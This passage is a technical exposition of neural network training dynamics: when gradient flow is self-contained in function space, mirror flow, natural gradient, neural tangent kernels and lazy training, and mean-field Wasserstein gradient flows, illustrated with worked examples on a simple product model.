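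The flow is self-contained for the path products but not necessarily for the function. The path products determine the network's output only while each ReLU stays on the same side of its kink for every training input. Different path products can also give the same function, for instance when two neurons compute the same thing and part of one's contribution shifts to the other.

### Deep linear networks and a changed metric

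A linear network with two 2 × 2 matrices U and V has eight parameters. The four entries of UVᵀ and the three conserved quantities in UᵀU − VᵀV give only seven numbers, so one more is needed to determine the parameters. The kernel generally depends on this eighth number, but not when UᵀU − VᵀV = λI for some number λ. In that case, the eighth number is an angle by which we can rotate the hidden neurons, replacing U and V with UR and VR for a rotation matrix R, and this rotation leaves the kernel unchanged.

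The flow follows from a short calculation. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Z = UVᵀ. The product moves according to

dZ/dt = −(UUᵀG + GVVᵀ).

Substituting VᵀV = UᵀU − λI into ZZᵀ = U(VᵀV)Uᵀ gives ZZᵀ = (UUᵀ)² − λUUᵀ, a quadratic equation for the matrix UUᵀ. If U and V are square and invertible, its positive solution is

UUᵀ = (λ/2)I + √((λ²/4)I + ZZᵀ).

The formula for VVᵀ has −λ in place of λ and ZᵀZ in place of ZZᵀ. For 1 × 1 matrices, adding the two formulas gives the product model's factor √(c² + 4a²).

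Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, treat networks with N layers, W = W_N ⋯ W₁, under squared loss. They call the layers balanced if W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for every pair of neighbours. Gradient flow preserves this condition, and the product then follows

dW/dt = −Σ_j (WWᵀ)^((N−j)/N) ∇L(W) (WᵀW)^((j−1)/N), with j running from 1 to N.

The fractional powers make the network learn faster in directions where W is already large. For W = diag(1, 0.01), the flow multiplies the entries of the gradient as follows:

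| Entry of the gradient | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Off the diagonal | 1 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0065 |

This is steepest descent under a different definition of distance. A Riemannian metric is an inner product that varies from point to point. Bah and colleagues define one by applying the inverse of the operation above to one of the two directions before taking their dot product. Under this metric, a change in a direction where W is small counts as long, so steepest descent avoids it. They note that earlier work had shown that this flow can't be described as an ordinary gradient flow with a fixed inner product.

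Under the new metric, W can move only along the set of matrices with its current rank. If the training inputs span the whole input space, a balanced flow therefore keeps the rank of W at every finite time, although the rank can drop in the limit. The rank can change in finite time when the layers are unbalanced. In the product model, the starting point (0, 1) gives a slope of zero, which is a matrix of rank zero, and the rank immediately rises to one.

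### Mirror flow

Some self-contained flows have a further structure that makes their end points easier to find. Let w be the quantities that determine the model, such as its slope or coefficients, and let R be a strictly convex function of w. Mirror flow applies the loss gradient to ∇R(w) instead of to w:

d∇R(w)/dt = −∇L(w), or equivalently dw/dt = −(∇²R(w))⁻¹ ∇L(w).

Here ∇²R is the matrix of second derivatives of R. When R = ‖w‖²/2, mirror flow is ordinary gradient flow. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example w_i = x_i², where x follows ordinary gradient flow. Since dw_i/dx_i = 2x_i, the flow multiplies the i-th loss derivative by 4x_i² = 4w_i. The second derivative of R must therefore be 1/(4w_i), which makes R one quarter of the negative entropy Σ w_i(ln w_i − 1). The flow is then d(ln w_i)/dt = −4 ∂L/∂w_i, so the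 gradient sets the percentage rate at which each coefficient grows or shrinks.

The product model with c ≠ 0 is also a mirror flow. We need R″(a) = 1/√(c² + 4a²), and integrating gives R′(a) = ½ arcsinh(2a/|c|). With a single slope, such an R exists whenever the kernel is positive. With several coefficients, the inverse of M must be the second-derivative matrix of one function R, which is a strong restriction. The model z = uv with a vector v of two or more entries does not satisfy it, even though its flow is self-contained.

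Li and colleagues show that, under mild regularity conditions, gradient flow is mirror flow whenever the parametrization is what they call commuting. The function R then depends on the parametrization and the starting point but not on the loss. A parametrization commutes if, when the parameters follow the gradient of one coefficient w_i for a while and that of another, w_j, for a while, the order never affects where they end up. Models with separate parameters for each coefficient, such as w_i = u_i v_i, commute because the two gradients move different parameters. Matrix products generally do not, because different entries share parameters. Li and colleagues also prove the converse, that every mirror flow arises from gradient flow under some commuting parametrization. R also helps to identify which solution the flow selects when many fit the data.

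### Products of wide matrices

Large random initial matrices are not exactly balanced. Tao asks which of them still give a closed flow when the hidden layer is wide. The model is again Z = UVᵀ, where U is n × r and V is m × r, with r larger than both n and m. Each matrix must have linearly independent rows. Tao calls the flow closed if Z determines the whole kernel along every run from the given start, for any smooth loss.

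The answer depends on the eigenvalues of the conserved matrix S = UᵀU − VᵀV and on the joint rank, which is the rank of U stacked on top of V. Closure occurs in two cases:

| Joint rank | Required eigenvalues of S |
|---|---|
| The larger of n and m | one value λ, repeated as many times as the joint rank, and zero otherwise |
| n + m | one positive value n times, one negative value m times, and zero otherwise |

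If the joint rank at initialization lies between these two ranks, the function's motion does not depend on the function alone. Narrower networks with UᵀU − VᵀV = λI already produce the closed flows, in which it does.

Random matrices almost never meet these conditions. Suppose n = m = 2, r = 4 and the entries are independent Gaussians. S then has two positive and two negative eigenvalues, and closure requires the two eigenvalues of each sign to be equal, which has probability zero. Tao proves that the probability of meeting the conditions is zero for every continuous distribution of the entries, unless n = m = 1.

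In that exception U and V are single rows, u and v, and their product z = u · v is one number. S has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so no eigenvalues have to coincide. To also check closure directly, let k = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² and let g be minus the derivative of the loss with respect to z. Then dz/dt = gk and dk/dt = 4gz, so k² − 4z² is constant and z determines k. Two random vectors therefore give a self-contained flow with probability one.

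Another of Tao's examples shows that a model's outputs don't always determine its kernel. The model has parameters x, y and s and two outputs, x and y + x²s. The parameters (½, 0, 0) and (½, −1/20, 1/5) both give the outputs (½, 0), but the kernel entry that links the two outputs, 2xs, is 0 for the first and 1/5 for the second. Tao also proves that training this model from the origin on two quadratic losses with the same curvature can take the parameters along different routes to the same outputs but different kernels.

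The classification concerns exact closure for all losses, so it does not rule out an approximate equation or one that holds for a particular loss. It also covers only gradient flow, and finite steps need a separate analysis. A somewhat larger description, made up of the matrices UUᵀ, UVᵀ and VVᵀ, does close, because together they determine their own velocities from any start. Their total number of entries depends on n and m but not on the width r.

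### Forcing the property with natural gradient

Instead of looking for starts that give a self-contained flow, we can change the update rule. Natural gradient chooses the parameter velocity whose effect on the function comes closest to the negative functional gradient. For squared loss, it minimises the average over the data of

(∇f(x) · dθ/dt + f(x) − y)².

Setting the derivative with respect to dθ/dt to zero gives

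F dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where F is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ.

If F is not invertible, the method takes the shortest solution. Multiplying the gradient by a matrix in this way is called preconditioning.

In the product model, ∇f(1) = (v, u) and ∇L = (a − 2)(v, u). The matrix F multiplies the vector (v, u) by u² + v², so the shortest solution is

(du/dt, dv/dt) = −(a − 2)(v, u)/(u² + v²).

Taking the dot product with (v, u) cancels the denominator and leaves

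da/dt = −(a − 2).

This is the direct model's flow for all u and v except at the origin, where the denominator is zero. The parameters still move along (v, u), so u² − v² stays constant, but its value no longer affects the slope.

A finite step brings the parameters back. One step of size η produces the slope

a_new = a + η(2 − a) + η²(2 − a)² a/(u² + v²)².

The first-order change is the same for all parameters, but the second-order term depends on u² + v². With η = 0.1 and slope 1:

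| Start (u, v) | After an ordinary step | After a natural-gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.21 | 1.1025 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1.435 | 1.1006 |
| (4, 0.25) | 2.616 | 1.10004 |

The direct model goes to 1.1. Near the origin the discrepancy can be large. From (0.1, 0.1), the intended slope after one step is 0.209, but the actual slope is 1.199, because a small kernel requires a large parameter step. Damping, a common remedy, adds a small multiple ε of the identity to F. In the product model this multiplies the slope's speed by (u² + v²)/(u² + v² + ε), so the parameters affect the flow again, though only slightly when the kernel is much larger than ε.

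In larger models, natural gradient can only move the function in directions that the current parameters make available. A hidden neuron with zero outgoing weight contributes nothing to the function, but its incoming weights determine what it could contribute next. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different natural-gradient flows. If the kernel matrix on the training inputs is invertible, the motion of the training outputs depends only on their current values, but the motion of the outputs at other inputs may still depend on the parameters.

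The method also takes a lot of computation, since F has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Researchers in scientific computing use it to train networks that represent quantum wave functions or solutions of differential equations, where high accuracy can justify the extra computation. Quantum physicists call a version of it stochastic reconfiguration.

### Learning rates measured in function space

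It takes less computation to control only how far the function moves and leave the direction to the usual optimizer. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) measured the distance between two networks as the average difference between their outputs and proposed a learning rule that limits this distance at each update.

In *Function-Space Learning Rates*, Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2025) define a weight matrix's function-space learning rate as the root-mean-square change in the outputs, to first order, when the optimizer updates only that matrix. Computing every output's change would take one backward pass per output and example. They avoid this by multiplying each output by an independent draw from a standard normal distribution and adding the results. If two outputs change by 3 and 4, for example, this sum changes by an amount with variance 3² + 4² = 25. Estimating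 the variance therefore gives the size of the change, and each random sample needs only one backward pass. To reduce the number of samples needed, they also assume a simple correlation structure within each matrix, which introduces some bias.

The FLeRM method uses these measurements to transfer learning rates from a small model to a larger one. It records the small model's function-space learning rates during training, then adjusts the ordinary learning rate of each matrix in the larger model so that its function-space learning rates match those of the small model.

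In the product model, a step of size 0.1 from (1, 1) changes the slope by 0.1 through u and by 0.1 through v. From (2, 0.5), the same step size changes it by 0.025 through u and 0.4 through v. Matching the contributions from (1, 1) requires a step size of 0.4 for u and 0.025 for v, which takes the parameters to (2.2, 0.55). The new slope is 1.21, the same as from (1, 1). With a step size of 0.1 for both parameters, it would be 1.435.

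Milsom and colleagues tested FLeRM on small residual networks trained on images and small transformers trained on text. The best learning rate changed much less with width than under standard training, and the method also worked across changes in depth, initialization scale and LoRA rank. FLeRM matches the size of each matrix's effect, but the direction in which the function moves still depends on the parameters, so the flow is not self-contained.

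## Very wide networks with a fixed kernel

The simplest self-contained flows have a kernel that never changes, and Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that very wide neural networks approach this case. In their networks, all parameters start as independent standard normal numbers, and each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of neurons feeding into it. As the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another, the initial kernel, which is random in a finite network, converges to a deterministic kernel that depends only on the depth, the activation and the scale of the initial parameters. The kernel also stays at this limit during training, up to any fixed time.

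The theorem requires an activation with bounded first and second derivatives. The loss derivatives, summed over training, must also stay bounded as the network widens, which holds for squared loss because the errors shrink. The theorem does not cover ReLU because of its kink, but Jacot and colleagues thought the smoothness conditions unnecessary and used ReLU in their experiments.

### Small changes that add up

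A two-layer network with p hidden neurons shows how the kernel can stay still while the function changes. Let

f(x) = (1/√p) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x),

where σ is the activation. Its derivative with respect to a_j is σ(w_j · x)/√p, and its derivative with respect to w_j is a_j σ′(w_j · x)x/√p. The kernel is therefore

K(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ_j [σ(w_j · x)σ(w_j · x′) + a_j² σ′(w_j · x)σ′(w_j · x′) x · x′].

This is an average over neurons, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as p grows. The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden weights.

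Each weight has a velocity of order 1/√p, so over a fixed time it moves by order 1/√p. The kernel is an average whose terms also change by order 1/√p, so it changes by no more than that. The output is a sum of p contributions, each of which changes by order 1/p. Because gradient flow moves all the weights to reduce the same errors, these changes add up to order one. With 10,000 neurons, a typical weight moves by about 0.01 and a neuron's contribution changes by about 0.0001, but the output changes by about 1.

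A wide version of the product model allows an exact check. Let f(x) = (1/√p) Σ_j u_j v_j x, and fit it to the point x = 1, y = 2. Every u_j starts at 1, while half of the v_j start at 1 and half at −1, so the initial slope a is zero. Gradient flow conserves K(1, 1)² − 4a²/p, which means that K(1, 1) rises from 2 to √(4 + 16/p):

| Width p | Largest change in a weight | K(1, 1) at the start | K(1, 1) at the end |
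|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2 | 2.0004 |

The slope goes from 0 to 2 in every row. The kernel changes even less than the general estimate allows, because the effects of growing weights in one half of the network and shrinking weights in the other nearly cancel.

For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues compute the limiting kernel one layer at a time. Let S_ℓ(x, x′) be the covariance, over random initial parameters, of a layer-ℓ neuron's weighted sums for the inputs x and x′. Both S_1 and K_1 equal x · x′/d + β², where d is the input dimension and β sets the scale of the biases. If g is a Gaussian random function with covariance S_ℓ, then

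S_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = E[σ(g(x))σ(g(x′))] + β²,

K_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = K_ℓ(x, x′) E[σ′(g(x))σ′(g(x′))] + S_{ℓ+1}(x, x′).

On inputs of length 1, the limiting kernel of a network with at least one hidden layer is positive definite if the activation is not a polynomial. The kernel matrix of any finite set of distinct inputs is then invertible, so the flow can fit any target values on those inputs.

Since the parameters stay so close to their starting values θ₀, we can replace the network with its linearisation, f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀), which is linear in the parameters but usually very nonlinear in x. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recast the kernel result in this form in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*. In their experiments, networks of practical size also made predictions close to those of their linearised versions.

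### The scale of the output

Width alone does not cause this behaviour. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace it to the scale of the model's output, and call the regime lazy training. A rough calculation gives their criterion. Let E be the size of the initial error, J the size of the output's first derivative in the parameters and H the size of its second derivative. Correcting the error requires a parameter change of about E/J. This changes the first derivative by about HE/J, which as a fraction of J is

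EH/J².

If this ratio is small, the model can fit the data before its kernel changes much. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both J and H by α, so it divides the ratio by α, provided that the initial error does not grow. The initial error does not grow if the output starts at zero.

The original product model, with only two parameters, can therefore be lazy. Let the slope be a = α(uv − 1), starting from u = v = 1, and divide the loss by α² to keep the speed of training comparable. The slope then follows da/dt = (u² + v²)(2 − a). It reaches 2 when uv = 1 + 2/α, and since u and v stay equal, u² + v² ends at 2 + 4/α:

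| α | uv at the end | u² + v² at the start | u² + v² at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 2 | 2.04 |

Chizat and colleagues prove the same result for smooth models in general. If the initial output is zero, then over any fixed training time the parameters move by order 1/α, and the outputs of the model and its linearisation differ by order 1/α. The loss does not have to be convex.

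The effect of width depends on the factor c that multiplies the sum over neurons. For a two-layer network with p random neurons, the expected ratio is at most of order 1/√p + 1/(pc). This bound goes to zero as the network widens if c = 1/√p. With c = 1/p, the second term stays at order one, and the neurons can keep moving at any width.

### Solving the flow by eigenvectors

With a fixed kernel and squared loss, the flow is a linear differential equation with constant coefficients. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, without the usual division by n, the list of training errors e obeys

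de/dt = −Ge,

where G is the kernel matrix. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the error shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of all the other eigenvectors.

Take two data points whose kernel matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.5, and (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.5. The average of the two errors therefore decays three times as fast as their difference. Suppose the answers are 3 and 1 and training starts from the zero function. The answers split into 2 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (1, −1), which gives the following outputs:

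| Time | Average error remaining | Difference remaining | Output at point 1 | Output at point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 78% | 1.28 | 0.83 |
| 1.3 | 14% | 52% | 2.19 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1% | 22% | 2.75 | 1.20 |
| limit | 0% | 0% | 3 | 1 |

The second output passes its correct value, 1, and later returns to it. The total loss falls the whole time, but a single example's error can grow because the kernel links it to the other example.

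Gradient descent on the linearised model multiplies each error component by 1 − ηλ per step. It converges if all these factors lie strictly between −1 and 1, so the step size η must be below 2/1.5, or about 1.33. With η = 1, the factors are −0.5 for the average error and 0.5 for the difference, so both shrink. With η = 1.4, they are −1.1 and 0.3, so the average error oscillates and grows while the difference shrinks quickly.

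The eigenvalues can differ widely on real data. For 512 handwritten digits and a network of width 10,000, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues of the kernel, averaged over the data, were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to an almost constant function, so the network adjusts the overall level of its output about 42 times as fast as it learns the next component. They also trained networks towards a target that differed from the initial function only by a multiple of the second component. In the infinite-width limit, the function moves to this target in a straight line. Among the widths they tried (100, 1,000 and 10,000), wider networks strayed less from this line.

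### The interpolating function of least norm

The same solution gives the output at inputs outside the training set. Let k(x) be the list of kernel values K(x, x_i), y the list of answers and f₀ the initial function, whose training outputs form the list F₀. Integrating df/dt(x) = −k(x) · e(t) gives

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ G⁻¹(I − e^(−Gt))(y − F₀).

As t goes to infinity, the exponential vanishes if G is invertible. From a zero start, the limit is

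f_∞(x) = Σ c_i K(x, x_i), with c = G⁻¹y.

In the example, c = (10/3, −2/3). Inputs 0 and 1 with the kernel 2^(−|x − x′|) give the matrix above, and the fitted function is then about 1.89 at x = 0.5 and 0.5 at x = 2.

Among all functions in the kernel's Hilbert space that fit the data, f_∞ has the smallest norm. Any other such function equals f_∞ + h, where h is a nonzero function that equals zero at every training input. By the reproducing property, ⟨f_∞, h⟩ = Σ c_i h(x_i) = 0. The squared norm of f_∞ + h is therefore ‖f_∞‖² + ‖h‖², which is larger than ‖f_∞‖².

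A network with standard random parameters doesn't start from the zero function. Training then adds the correction f_∞ − f₀, which has the least norm among all corrections that fit the data, and part of the random initial function remains between the data points. Jacot and colleagues show that the infinitely wide network's final output is the least-norm interpolating function plus a Gaussian random function that is zero at the training inputs. Researchers can remove the random part by subtracting the initial output from the model, or by pairing every neuron with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign, so that the two initially cancel.

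### Stopping early

By time t, training has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the component with eigenvalue λ. Stopping early therefore leaves components with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted. These components often contain more noise than signal, because independent noise of equal variance in the training labels spreads evenly over all eigenvectors, while the functions people want to learn usually vary smoothly and lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

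Suppose that both correct answers in the example are 2, and that noise has changed them to 3 and 1. The signal lies along (1, 1) and the noise along (1, −1). The summed squared distance between the network's outputs and the correct answers falls from 8 at the start to about 0.62 at t = 1.3, then rises to 2 as training fits the noise. If the signal lay along (1, −1) instead, early stopping would remove mostly signal.

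Ridge regression has a similar effect. It adds a penalty (μ/2)‖f‖² to the loss and fits a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of each component. With μ = 1/t, this fraction and 1 − e^(−λt) are both close to λt when λt is small and close to 1 when it is large. Both methods suppress the slow components because fitting a component of size s in the answers adds s²/λ to the squared norm of the function. In the example, the (1, −1) component contributes a fifth of the answers' squared length but 43% of the squared norm of the fitted function.

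The 2026 proton study by Chiefa and colleagues, where a few fast components were enough to recover the known true functions, shows how much it can matter when training stops. With the kernel fixed at its value late in training, the formula had about 106 components to fit, on timescales spanning some 14 orders of magnitude. It had fitted only about 30 of them by epoch 20,000, where the actual training ended. Extending the formula to ten million epochs made both the central values and the uncertainties drastically worse.

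### How far kernels move in practice

In early experiments, Jacot and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a simple function for 200 steps and found that the kernel grew visibly at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. In a separate regression test with four data points, even networks of width 50 ended with a distribution of functions close to the infinite-width prediction, so a moderate change in the kernel does not necessarily change the result much.

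The proton fits provide detailed measurements for much narrower networks, with two hidden layers of 25 and 20 neurons. In the first of these studies, *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025) fitted a single function that describes the proton's structure. The kernel changed markedly for about the first 20,000 epochs, by up to 6% between successive measurements. Several of the smaller leading eigenvalues grew by a factor of 10 to 100, and the loss dropped sharply at the same time. The kernel then settled, and the fixed-kernel formula reproduced the rest of training well. However, a kernel taken from early in training could not bring a newly initialised network to the true function.

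In the 2026 study, Chiefa and colleagues fitted eight functions at once with the same hidden-layer widths, and this time the largest eigenvalues stayed roughly constant after a short initial phase. Even the kernel from initialisation tracked training well, although the parameters moved by about 60% of their initial length. They then varied only the size of the initial weights. When they cubed the usual variances, which reduces the variance of the weights between the hidden layers from 0.044 to about 0.00009, the loss stalled on a plateau and then fell abruptly, while most of the 50 leading eigenvalues grew by several orders of magnitude. Width was the same in all these runs, so the change came from the initial scale, as the analysis of lazy training would suggest. These are small networks trained by plain gradient descent on a single physical input variable, so the amount of drift in them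 is no guide to the amount in a large image or language model.

### A convergence proof for posterior estimation

In the fixed-kernel regime, theorists can use convexity in function space to analyse how a network trains. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (McNamara, Loper and Regier, NeurIPS 2024) does this for neural posterior estimation, which infers an unknown quantity z from data x using a simulator that generates pairs (z, x). A network maps x to the parameters η = f(x) of a probability distribution q(z; η), which should approximate the posterior, the distribution of z given x. Training minimises the average of −log q(z; f(x)) over simulated pairs. Up to a constant, this is the average forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly q approximates the posterior.

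If q belongs to an exponential family, such as the Gaussians, then

−log q(z; η) = A(η) − η · T(z) + terms without η.

T(z) is a fixed list of statistics of z, and the second-derivative matrix of A is their covariance matrix. If none of the statistics is redundant, this matrix is positive definite, so the loss is strictly convex as a functional and has at most one minimiser f\*.

The proof first considers the flow under the limiting kernel, starting from zero. By the same argument that gives the 1/t bound for convex functionals, its excess loss at time T is at most ‖f\*‖²/(2T). McNamara and colleagues choose T large enough to make this less than ε/2. They then compare this flow with that of a finite network up to time T. Grönwall's inequality, which limits how fast a small discrepancy in a differential equation can grow, bounds the distance between the two functions by a constant times

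T e^(CT) × (the largest difference between the kernels),

where C is another constant. This difference vanishes as the width grows, so a wide enough network has a loss within ε of the minimum at time T.

The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with the factor 1/√p, Gaussian hidden weights and output weights that start at zero. The inputs must lie in a closed, bounded set, and the loss derivatives must be bounded and Lipschitz. The limiting kernel must be positive definite, and f\* must exist and have finite norm in the kernel's Hilbert space. This last assumption excludes targets outside the space, however well a trained network might approximate them. Because of the exponential factor, the proof gives no practical estimate of the required width.

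McNamara and colleagues tested this regime directly by training networks of width 64, 256 and 1,024 to infer an angle from a point on a circle, then comparing each network with its linearised version. The gap in held-out log-likelihood shrank with width and almost disappeared at 1,024.

Their other experiments change the objective. In the first, networks inferred the positions of five labelled clusters, where swapping two labels fits the data equally well. Training on the forward KL put the clusters in the right order in all 100 runs, while training on the usual objective, the evidence lower bound, did so in only two or three. In the second, training on the forward KL recovered the rotation angle of a set of handwritten digits from every starting angle they tried, while training on a likelihood-based objective often got stuck. These networks had more complicated architectures than the theorem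 covers. The results support choosing a convex loss functional, but they don't show that the kernels stayed fixed.

### The objection from feature learning

In the fixed-kernel regime, the features of an input are the derivatives ∇f(x; θ₀), which depend only on the input and the random initial parameters. Training changes only the coefficients that combine them. The hidden layers contribute to the change in the output, as the second term of the two-layer kernel shows, but each neuron still responds to almost the same inputs as at initialization.

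A fixed kernel is a serious limitation when only a few directions in the input matter. The limiting kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle between them, so it treats all directions in the input space alike. Chizat and colleagues trained networks on data generated by a network of three neurons. When the initial weights were small, the trained network's neurons turned towards the three directions that generated the data. When they were large, the neurons barely moved, though the network still fitted the training data. In 100 dimensions, the test error rose with the scale of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model.

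They found a large gap on real images too. They trained widened versions of two standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and multiplied the output by ten million to make them lazy:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
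| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Linear methods with other fixed features reached 82.3% and 84.2% on the same task. The low training accuracies show that the linearised networks had not fitted their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to very unequal eigenvalues, which make some components extremely slow to learn. The gap of 28 to 34 points in test accuracy therefore reflects both slow optimisation and the lack of learned features.

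In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) reduced the first problem. Their kernel for an infinitely wide convolutional network reached 77.4% on CIFAR-10, about six points below the corresponding trained network. A well-chosen architecture can thus supply useful features without any training.

The objection is weaker when the initial features already suit the task, as in the proton fits with eight functions. It is also weaker after an initial phase of feature learning, as in the 2025 proton fit, where the kernel adapted to the data before becoming nearly constant. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned features, which may help explain why Malladi and colleagues often found kernel-like behaviour there. For networks trained from scratch on difficult tasks, the evidence favours Chizat and colleagues' conclusion that well-performing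 networks are far from the fixed-kernel limit.

The features of an infinitely wide network can still change during training. In the three-neuron experiment, the test error was high as the width grew with the factor 1/√p, but it stayed close to zero with the factor 1/p, which lets the neurons move.

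## Wide networks as a distribution of neurons

Dividing the sum over neurons by the width p, instead of by √p, turns a two-layer network into an average:

f(x) = (1/p) Σ_j φ(x; w_j).

Here w_j lists all the parameters of neuron j, and φ(x; w_j) is the neuron's contribution, such as c max(0, v · x) for a ReLU neuron with incoming weights v and outgoing weight c. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so a probability distribution μ over parameter settings describes the network completely:

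f_μ(x) = ∫ φ(x; w) dμ(w).

A network with p neurons corresponds to a distribution with mass 1/p at each w_j. As p grows, the distribution can approach a smooth density. Theorists call this the mean-field limit. The name comes from the physics of large groups of particles that each respond to the average effect of the others.

### How the neurons move

Write F(μ) = L(f_μ) for the loss of the network that μ describes. Adding a small mass ε of neurons at w changes the function by εφ(x; w). To first order, it changes the loss by εΨ(w), where

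Ψ(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ′_i φ(x_i; w).

Ψ is the first variation of the loss with respect to the distribution, so adding neurons at w would lower the loss wherever Ψ(w) is negative.

The derivative of the loss with respect to w_j is ∇Ψ(w_j)/p. This would make neurons slower in wider networks, so the usual convention multiplies the speed by p. Each neuron then follows

dw/dt = −∇Ψ_t(w).

All neurons move downhill on the same landscape Ψ_t. The landscape itself changes during training, because it depends on the errors and therefore on all the neurons together. The distribution obeys the continuity equation

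∂μ_t/∂t = div(μ_t ∇Ψ_t),

which expresses conservation of mass. The amount of mass in a region changes only when neurons cross its boundary.

The distribution of neurons in a finite network trained by gradient flow on its parameters solves the continuity equation exactly, as Chizat and Bach (2018) prove in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*. For any smooth function g of the parameters, the average of g over the neurons changes at the rate −(1/p) Σ ∇g(w_j) · ∇Ψ_t(w_j). Multiplying the continuity equation by g and integrating by parts gives the same rate. Finite and infinite networks therefore follow the same equation and differ only in their starting distribution. If the starting distributions of wider and wider networks converge, their flows converge to the flow from the limiting distribution.

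The wide product model illustrates both points. Let f(x) = (1/p) Σ_j u_j v_j x, with the same data point and starting parameters as in the fixed-kernel example. For every even p, half the neurons start at (1, 1) and half at (1, −1), so the distribution of neurons follows the same path at every even width. When the slope reaches 2, the first group has moved to about (2.06, 2.06) and the second to about (0.49, −0.49). The kernel K(1, 1) has then risen from 2 to 4.47 regardless of width, whereas with the factor 1/√p it barely changed at large widths.

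### Steepest descent in Wasserstein distance

The continuity equation is a gradient flow if we measure distances between distributions with the Wasserstein distance W₂. Its square, W₂(μ, ν)², is the smallest average squared distance that mass has to travel to turn μ into ν. Moving all the mass by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1, and so does moving 1% of the mass by 1, because 0.01 × 1² = 0.1².

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, describe the flow through small proximal steps. Each step from μ chooses the distribution ν that minimises

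F(ν) + W₂(μ, ν)²/(2η).

Suppose the step takes each neuron from w to T(w). To first order, the loss changes by the average of Ψ(T(w)) − Ψ(w), while the penalty is the average of ‖T(w) − w‖²/(2η). Since both are averages over neurons, we can minimise their sum separately for each neuron, which gives

T(w) = w − η∇Ψ(T(w)).

This is a proximal step for a single neuron, and it becomes dw/dt = −∇Ψ(w) as η goes to zero. A jump to a distant point with a much lower Ψ would reduce the loss by a fixed amount per unit of mass, but its penalty grows like 1/η, so such jumps don't occur when η is small.

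The energy-decay identity takes the form

dF/dt = −∫ ‖∇Ψ_t(w)‖² dμ_t(w),

so the flow stops only if ∇Ψ is zero at every neuron.

### Convex for mixtures, not for movement

The function f_μ is linear in μ, so if L is convex, F is convex along mixtures, which gradually remove neurons from one distribution and add neurons from another. The flow can't remove and add neurons this way because it moves each neuron along a continuous path.

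In the product model, the neurons (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both fit the data point, and so does any mixture of them. Moving all the neurons from one point to the other along a straight line raises the loss on the way, because they pass through (0, 0).

Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to a gas. If the gas occupies two separate regions, the share of its mass in each cannot change while they remain separate, even if moving mass between them would lower the loss.

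Because of the same limitation, a stationary point need not be a minimum. With a convex loss, a distribution is a global minimiser among all non-negative distributions of mass exactly when Ψ is zero at the neurons present and non-negative everywhere else. Stationarity only requires ∇Ψ to vanish at the neurons present. If all the neurons of the product model are at (0, 0), then Ψ(u, v) = −2uv. Its gradient is zero at the origin, so the flow stays there. But Ψ(1, 1) = −2, so adding neurons at (1, 1) would lower the loss.

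Fernández-Real and Figalli, in *The Continuous Formulation of Shallow Neural Networks as Wasserstein-Type Gradient Flows*, point out that a flow that starts with a fixed number of point masses never gains more. Such a flow therefore generally can't reach a minimiser that needs more point masses. Even infinitely many neurons can fail to reach a minimiser. For example, if all the neurons in the product model start on the line u = −v, they flow into the origin, however they are spread along the line.

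### When the limit must be a global minimum

Chizat and Bach found conditions under which the flow avoids these traps. Their main theorem assumes the following:

- **Convexity.** The loss functional L is convex and differentiable, with some control on how fast its derivative changes.
- **Homogeneity.** Multiplying a neuron's parameters by any λ > 0 multiplies its contribution by λ². Both uvx and c max(0, v · x) have this property.
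- **Spread.** The neurons start in a bounded region, and their distribution blocks every path from some small sphere around the origin to a larger one. A uniform distribution on a sphere between the two does this, but no finite set of neurons can.
- **Regularity.** The contribution φ is differentiable with a locally Lipschitz derivative, and Ψ meets a technical condition that excludes pathological level sets.
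- **Convergence.** The distribution converges to some limit in Wasserstein distance.

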